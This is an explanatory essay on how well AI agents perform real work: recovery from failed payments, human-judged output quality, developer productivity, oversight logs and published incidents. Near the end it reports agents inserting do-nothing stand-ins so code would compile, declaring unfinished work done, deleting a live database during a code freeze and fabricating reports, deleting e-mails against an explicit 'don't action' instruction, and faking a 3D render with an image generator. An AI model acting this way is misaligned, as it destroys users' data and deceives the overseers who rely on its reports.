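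AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's working folder and cannot undo a payment or a message. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that involve outside services. Suppose an agent renews a subscription for $1,200. The payment goes through, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the agent sees an error. If it sends the request again, the customer may pay twice.

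The researchers ran 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or making a bank transfer, both normally and with a fault of this kind. They calculated how often an agent recovered on tasks it had completed in the normal run. Two small Llama models completed 84% of the normal runs but recovered from only 47% of the lost confirmations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 completed about as many normal runs. When the harness resent failed requests, these two models recovered 21% and 22% of the time, and they produced duplicate actions in 66% and 51% of all their runs with a fault.

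A more capable model therefore gave no protection. The harness's retry rule helps explain this, because it automatically resent failed requests up to three times. The experiment tests that rule at least as much as the model's judgement.

How well a remedy worked depended on when the connection failed. These are the recovery rates for Gemini and GLM together on the four workflows that the researchers could interrupt at all three points:

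| When the fault occurred | Send the request again | Send it again with an identifying key | Check what happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service did anything | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| While the service was making the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

The key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. It made little difference here because none of these four services tracked keys. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services track them, the recovery rate after a lost confirmation rose from 33% to 97%, and the duplicates disappeared. The agent's developer cannot make this change alone, because the company that runs each service has to support it.

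Keys also suit ordinary software better than agents. Wang and colleagues point out that a model writes a new request when it retries, so the second version may differ slightly and no longer match the key. The keys in *UndoBench* depend on the exact content of the request, so they would miss a reworded duplicate and block a second, identical payment that the user wanted.

Checking first works with services that don't support keys, provided the agent can see what happened. When the fault occurred in the middle of a change, checking solved the problem in only one of the four workflows. In the others, the agent could not see the half-finished change or had no way to repair it. The exact percentages could easily differ for other services, since the main test had only 12 workflows and this comparison had four, but the practical advice depends less on them. Clicking "End plan" twice usually does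 no harm, but after a failed payment the agent should check the account before it pays again.

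## Whether the people who asked for the work can use it

An agent can finish a run without any of these faults and still produce something its user can't use. Most of the scores so far came from programs or from models acting as judges. Several studies instead used human judges, who were experts in the same trade, the maintainers of a software project, or the researchers who had posed the question.

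### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers have already completed, most of them bought on the platform Upwork. The projects include architectural plans, animations, sound effects and data analysis. Each project comes with a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the freelancer's finished version. The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5.

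Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if it is at least as good and "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators vote on each project, spending 11.4 minutes on average.

When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Many failures were obvious. Evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the agents' submissions and missing parts in 35.7%. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

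By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better models account for only part of this increase, because the testers also improved the setup. They ran the new models in Claude Code or Codex, with over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent opened each piece of work, criticised it and sent it back for revision. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has no scores for later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

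Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept it as finished work.

### Comparisons by experts

Agents do far better on *GDPval*, a test from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by people and models. They rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons.

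That figure also dates from autumn 2025, when the best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Both tests included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, so differences between the models can't explain most of the gap.

The kind of work probably matters most. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. In the Remote Labor Index, they deliberately included more design, video and 3D work, where an agent must operate specialised software and check the result by looking or listening. The agents' few successes there were mostly in audio, images, writing and data collection.

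GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also have different pass marks. An agent can win a GDPval comparison because the human's work was weak, even if a client would send both versions back. On the Remote Labor Index, a serious defect fails the work. GDPval's graders also agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and when graders disagree at random, weaker work still wins some comparisons. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time.

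The evidence suggests that project length doesn't explain the failures. The Center for AI Safety found that the success rate on the Remote Labor Index was flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. Agents can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. METR's time horizons therefore don't apply to this kind of work.

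GDPval is more relevant to someone who wants a report written, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to someone who wants an animation. In both tests, the agent can't ask the client questions, and the judges weren't going to use the work themselves.

### Code that passes its tests

A *pull request* is a proposed change to a software project. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it, and they have to maintain the code if they do. METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench problems. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each one.

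The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. An agent whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

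Some of these changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 had barely more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. That is progress for a maintainer, who can tidy up working code in a few minutes but may have to rewrite code that doesn't work.

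The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually revise the change after reading the maintainer's comments. METR thinks that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

### Research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which was only a few months old, and had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

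The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The authors also knew the questions better than any outside reviewer could, but having already answered them in their own way, they might have been less receptive to a different approach. Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The study is mainly valuable because it separates engineering from research within the same project, and the agents did well at the engineering, which a program can check.

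### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant finds it plausible that developers who mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were slower while thinking they were faster, but warns against applying the result to other tasks or later models.

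METR began a second trial in August 2025, by which time many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these changes in the time that tasks took with AI:

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
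| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

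METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures show, though its data are very weak evidence of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), chose assumptions that favour large effects and still found a speed-up of only about 20%. But no reanalysis can recover results for tasks that developers never submitted.

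Agents also make time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken them.

### From code to finished products

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) follows one company where management demanded greater output under a "2x mandate". AI came to write about 90% of the company's pull requests, and the total number rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025. The number of developers reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

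The company coped partly by having people review a smaller share of its pull requests. The share with at least one human reviewer fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were later 310, so the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

The company merged AI-written pull requests as often as others, but a merge is weaker evidence of quality when nobody has read the code. After the mandate, the AI-written pull requests that people did review received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge, even after allowing for their larger size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations elsewhere, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code.

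*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) looked for the same effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%. App stores gained some new apps, but people's total use of apps didn't grow.

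Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, and estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value this low means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula, with the two equally important at the start, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how a large increase in code can lead to a small increase in finished software.

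Besides review, another possible bottleneck is users' time. People have only so many hours to spend on their phones, so the flat use of apps may have little to do with quality. Developers may also save their work in smaller pieces when they use agents, which would raise the number of commits without adding anything useful.

### What it costs to check

In all of these settings, the agent produces a first version, and a person still has to check it and fix it if it isn't good enough. Whether delegation saves time depends on how long the checking and fixing take.

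Let H now be the time a person needs to do the task alone, D the time to write the instructions, C the time to check the result, and p the chance that the result is usable. If the person does the whole task over again whenever the result is bad, the expected time is

E = D + C + (1 − p)H

This is less than H only if p is greater than (D + C)/H.

Suppose a market report takes seven hours to write, 20 minutes to explain and an hour to check. An hour is slightly less than GDPval's graders needed for a comparison. The agent then has to succeed more than 19% of the time:

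| Chance that the report is usable | Expected time for the person |
|---|---|
| 15.8% | 7 hours 14 minutes |
| 47.6% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 44 minutes |

The top two rates are the best scores quoted above for the Remote Labor Index and GDPval. Delegating would waste a little time at the Remote Labor Index rate and save two hours at the GDPval rate.

A short job needs a much more reliable agent. If a job takes 30 minutes to do, 5 to explain and 15 to check, delegating it saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 67% of the time. GPT-6 Astra passes 62.5% of the everyday tasks in ShellBench, and at that rate delegating would take 31 minutes on average.

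When the first attempt fails, the person can ask for another. On ShellBench, Astra succeeded only 23% of the time after a failure. At that rate, a second attempt at the report is worthwhile, because it takes another hour to check and saves an average of 97 minutes of writing. A second attempt at the short job is not, because it takes 15 minutes to check and saves an average of 7. Repairing a bad result may also be quicker than starting again, for example when code works and only needs tidying, in which case delegation is more worthwhile than the formula indicates.

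Patwardhan and colleagues made a similar calculation for an expert who tries a model, reviews its work and does the job personally if the result is still unsatisfactory. They found that this could save time and money. Like the example here, their finding is calculated rather than based on observing experts at work.

So far we have assumed that the person catches every bad result. Suppose instead that the agent gets the report right 95% of the time, that checking catches three-quarters of the bad reports, and that each bad report that gets sent takes 20 hours to fix later. The expected total is then 111 minutes with the check and 80 without it, so skipping the check is quicker. But if fixing a bad report takes 100 hours, checking is quicker, at 171 minutes compared with 320.

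This decision is easy to get wrong because the person saves the hour immediately, while the harm from a mistake comes later and may fall on someone else. A company that counts pull requests will notice the time it saves on review long before it notices the errors.

### How quickly these results age

These studies can be criticized for describing agents that people no longer use. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under eight months. The ten developers who took part in both of METR's trials went from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speed-up within about a year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models make developers materially faster. The 19% slowdown is therefore no guide to how agents affect programmers' speed in late 2026, and GDPval's 47.6%, from a model released in August 2025, almost certainly understates what current models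 can do.

The findings about human effort may hold for longer. A better agent produces fewer bad results, but it may also produce more output to review, and a company can add agents faster than it can add experienced reviewers.

Mistakes in better work can also be harder to find. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. One submission included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly made from a 3D model. The agent had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software. Mazeika and colleagues expect human evaluators to disagree more as agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest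 using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

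## How long people let agents work alone and when they step in

Nobody grades most of the work people give to agents, but the companies that run the agents log how long an agent worked, when its user stopped it, and when it stopped to ask a question. These logs cover far more runs than any test does, and the runs are of tasks that people wanted done.

### Most turns are short

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. The most detailed results concern Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish. Anthropic timed each *turn*, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The length of a turn is roughly the time without human input defined earlier.

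The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Only the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. One turn in a thousand lasts longer than that, so a programmer who gives Claude Code 50 instructions a day would see such a turn about once every 20 working days.

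The growth was smooth, whereas Anthropic would expect jumps at each model release if ability alone were driving it. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also compares the longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long the tasks take humans. METR's figure is also the task length at which the agent fails half the time, so a user who checks its work much earlier may be judging it correctly.

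Anthropic has some better evidence from its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people also returned from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. The length of the longest turns therefore depends a good deal on who uses the product and for what, even when the model stays the same.

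Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, this time to study whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so they are poorly suited to tracking how one person's habits change.

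### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. Experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached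 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Many people who trusted the agent less had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions.

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies use its models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. People supervise individual actions least on the tasks where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong. Approving every action becomes impractical when a task involves hundreds of them.

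Claude also stops of its own accord. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These are the commonest reasons, as Claude classified them:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
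| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for a password or other access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

An interruption is therefore an unreliable sign of a mistake, since in some of these cases the agent had done exactly what the user needed. The agent's questions are also hard to interpret, because the logs record only the questions it asked, not those it should have asked. In the subscriptions task, an agent might ask for a login code, which it needs, but never ask whether the daughter still uses the music account.

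Only 0.8% of the API tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread randomly, a run of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can usually restore the previous version. Anthropic couldn't link API calls into whole runs, so it couldn't measure how many runs included an irreversible action.

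### Limits that developers set in advance

Claude Code users decide during a run whether to step in, while companies that build agents for their own staff or customers often decide beforehand. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* and surveyed people working on 86 systems in regular use or in a pilot, some of which may also have been covered in the interviews. Of the 60 people who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a human acted, and 47% said fewer than five.

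In the interviews, developers said they set these limits because problems were complex, the agent's plans varied from one run to the next, and long runs took too much time. Many also restricted what the agent could do. One agent investigates faults in a company's software and writes reports for engineers but cannot change the running system. Another, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need, and identifies risks, in that order.

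Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in some way like this. Under the definition used here, some of these systems are workflows or something between a workflow and an agent, so it isn't surprising that they stop after a few steps. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. The survey is good evidence that developers limited autonomy to make their systems more reliable, but weaker evidence of how long a less restricted agent could have continued.

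The data is also old. The researchers collected it between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. They recruited participants through their own professional networks and at events for people who build agents, and they advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some of the limits on agents may have loosened as models improved, though others, such as requiring approval before a payment, have more to do with who is responsible for a mistake.

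### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

These two studies give little evidence of how good the agents' work was. OpenAI has published estimates, most recently in November 2026, of how often agents succeed at tasks that its own research staff give them. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

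According to OpenAI's first report, in September, an AI agent it called an "agentic classifier" judged whether each task had succeeded. The hours were also estimates, since nobody had timed a person doing the same work. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can greatly affect the success rate. If 40 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be anything from 40% to 60%. These uncertain tasks are also likely to differ from the rest, because a program that crashes is easier to classify than an analysis that might be subtly wrong.

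The September report counted tasks that succeeded with human help, and people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November headline is about tasks that agents complete alone. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, so their figures don't form one series.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two that appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT:

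| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication and 58% for analysis to 43% for building research infrastructure. Infrastructure code has to work inside a large system that other people are changing at the same time, whereas an agent that monitors a training run mostly has to read numbers and notice when one looks wrong. This difference may explain why infrastructure has a lower rate, even though training with verifiable rewards alone should favour code.

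OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The effect could be large. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 30% to 70% of delegated tasks and coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 63% without the agent improving at either.

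A change in the mix of tasks may have affected the overall success rate. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were using agents more for every kind of work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates in the table. If these grew faster than the rest, the overall rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved. But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would lower the rate. To separate the effect of better agents from that of different tasks, OpenAI would have to test old and new models on the same set of requests.

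### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam thinks data of this kind show how misleading the benchmark horizons are. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. A projection from METR's results, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts the 80% horizons at about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, 33 and 41 times as long as Naam's estimates.

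Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the projections between June and October. A company that planned its staffing around the projections would get much less work from agents than it expected.

One common reply is that the two sides use different standards of success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, makes a related complaint about METR's most quoted figures, calling 50% a low bar and pointing out the lack of data at 95% or 99%. But Naam compares 80% with 80%, so this does not explain the 33-fold gap. It does affect how fast the real-world horizon seems to be growing. Fitting a curve of METR's type to OpenAI's two published rates, and treating each range of hours as its geometric midpoint, gives these rough horizons:

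| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success at 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon more than doubled, equivalent to doubling every five months. That is slower, but not dramatically slower, than METR's benchmark horizon, which has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At 80% success, it grew by less than a third in seven months. Both Naam and those who see rapid progress can therefore cite the same four percentages as support.

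The 80% row is much less certain because it comes from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks used to fit it. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. The row's agreement with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since Naam adjusted OpenAI's results first.

The benchmark figure is also uncertain. Nine hours is a projection, and Naam quotes an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from METR's chart. Using 4 hours instead would make the gap with OpenAI 15-fold.

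The human times may also measure different things. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, METR times skilled people who have no context for the particular task. Naam accepts that an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long such an expert would take, a 16-minute task at OpenAI might take the people METR times more than two and a half hours, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold. But ten is the top of the range, and the classifier may not be estimating such an expert's time, so this difference could explain most of the gap or only a modest part of it.

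METR acknowledges that its tasks are also cleaner than the ones researchers hand to agents, which explains the gap. The gap still matters because a manager deciding whether an agent can take over real work needs its success rate on that work, including badly explained requests. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* raised the same puzzle when the best horizon was about an hour, since people were still writing e-mails even though most take less time than that.

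A better objection to Naam's claim that the gap is widening is that people now delegate different tasks. If researchers respond to a better model by giving it harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the model improves. Within the four-to-eight-hour group, for example, they might move from well-specified repairs to vague investigations. A growing share of monitoring and technical questions would have the opposite effect, so OpenAI's figures could understate or overstate the improvement.

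People can also gain a lot from agents that are dependable only on short tasks. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* draws on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Even if METR is right, agents need not succeed at long tasks 80% of the time to produce that acceleration, because a researcher can start several runs, work on something else in the meantime and throw away the bad ones.

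OpenAI's staff evidently find this worthwhile. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These researchers can recognise a bad result in their own field. An agent that is right 46% of the time is much less useful to people who can't, so Naam's 80% standard is more relevant to them.

### Runs that nobody interrupts

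A log can record that an agent worked for three hours without an interruption, but not whether the user was following the work, glanced at it, or was asleep. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, suspects that many impressive stories of unattended work are cases of "silent failing", in which the agent made a mistake, declared success and carried on, and the user never found out.

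Gorman, who trains software developers, recommends *mutation testing*, which introduces small deliberate faults into the code and counts how many the project's tests detect. If the tests still pass, they would probably also miss the agent's accidental faults. Gorman reports that this usually reveals a high chance that the code is broken without its owner knowing, but gives no counts. Gorman also claims that nobody has corroborated evidence of reliable long unattended runs, which is hard to assess without a stated success rate. The suspicion is reasonable, though, since agents often report unfinished work as done.

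An invented example shows how little the rate of interruption reveals. Suppose 30% of an agent's runs go wrong, and compare a user who watches closely with one who mostly doesn't:

| | Watches closely | Watches little |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs that the user stops | 40% | 10% |
| Good runs that the user stops | 5% | 1% |
| All runs that the user stops | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| Bad runs among those not stopped | 21% | 28% |

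If the first user gradually came to behave like the second, interruptions would fall by three-quarters and the user would accept more bad work, with no change in the agent. On a company's dashboard, the drop in interruptions would look like a great improvement in the agent.

Close watching also gets harder as people run more agents. By October, OpenAI's researchers were each running nearly 46 hours of agent work a day (5.7 eight-hour days), 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent all eight hours of a workday supervising could give each hour of agent work about ten and a half minutes. At busy times, more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once, and over a tenth had at least 16.

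The researchers still review results. Some complained to OpenAI of "AI slop" that needs close checking before anyone builds on it, and TechRadar reports that assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human work to correct. In a log of interventions, such a run would look like a long stretch of successful autonomy, because the correction would be recorded elsewhere or not at all. The two six-day research projects whose results the original authors rejected would also have looked successful in such a log.

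To estimate how many uninterrupted runs are wrong, someone has to check a random sample of them. Checking only the runs that look suspicious would miss the confident mistakes. At some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a model scores how confident it is in each of the agent's answers, and experts review the low-scoring answers and a random share of the high-scoring ones. One of these teams runs the agent that prepares insurance approvals. Without such checks, the team might learn of a mistake only from a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

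## Reported cases of agents finishing long tasks or causing harm

For a few runs, the user or the company has published what the agent did and what resulted. Readers can't tell from a log alone whether an uninterrupted run went well. The most impressive success took 11 days in May 2026, and the best-known accidents took far less time.

### Translating half a million lines of code

Developers use Bun to run and test JavaScript software. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Jarred Sumner originally wrote Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May. Sumner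 estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

Up to 64 agents worked at once, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents didn't see the translating agent's reasoning and had instructions to assume its code was wrong.

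Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and the agents replaced some functions with stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and a few hours later the problem had stopped. Instructions weren't enough to keep tests from using up the machine's resources, so Sumner had the operating system limit their memory and processing time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

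He could check the result because Bun already had a set of tests that make nearly 1.4 million individual checks on Linux. The tests are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they work whether Bun itself is written in Zig or Rust. In two days of repairs, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

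The Bun team has since found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. In one case, an agent had set the size of a block of memory to a temporary value of 64 instead of 2,048, with a note that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. Bun could then track only 270,272 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. All the tests had passed despite this fault. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

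Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, but Willison (2026), an outsider, confirmed on 19 July that his copy of Claude Code contained the new Bun. The team had not yet made that version the standard release.

A year's work for three engineers is far longer than the working week in METR's latest results, but METR wouldn't count the port as a task of that length. Much of it splits into separate pieces, first the 1,448 files and then about 16,000 compiler errors. The old program also defined nearly everything the new one should do. A company that wants a new product has no original to compare it with, and usually no finished set of tests.

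### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, which offers tools for writing and hosting software. The app was meant to be the user interface for a database of business contacts. Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, but it ran commands that deleted the live database. Tom's Hardware reports that he discovered the loss on the ninth day and questioned the agent about it.

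The agent's answers made things worse. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin complained that it had fabricated reports and user data and had claimed that recovery was impossible. But Replit recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that the company's documentation described how to restore an app, including its database, to an earlier state. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" explains very little, because a model can write that whatever the cause was.

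Replit's setup offers a better explanation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) points out that the agent did its development work on the same database as the live site, so a command that would normally affect only test data could destroy real records. Lemkin had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission.

The second accident happened to Summer Yue, who directs Meta's research on keeping AI systems safe and in line with people's intentions. In February 2026 she connected OpenClaw to her main inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well on a test inbox for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026), but it deleted more than 200 e-mails from the real one. Yue saw this happening but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to her Mac mini.

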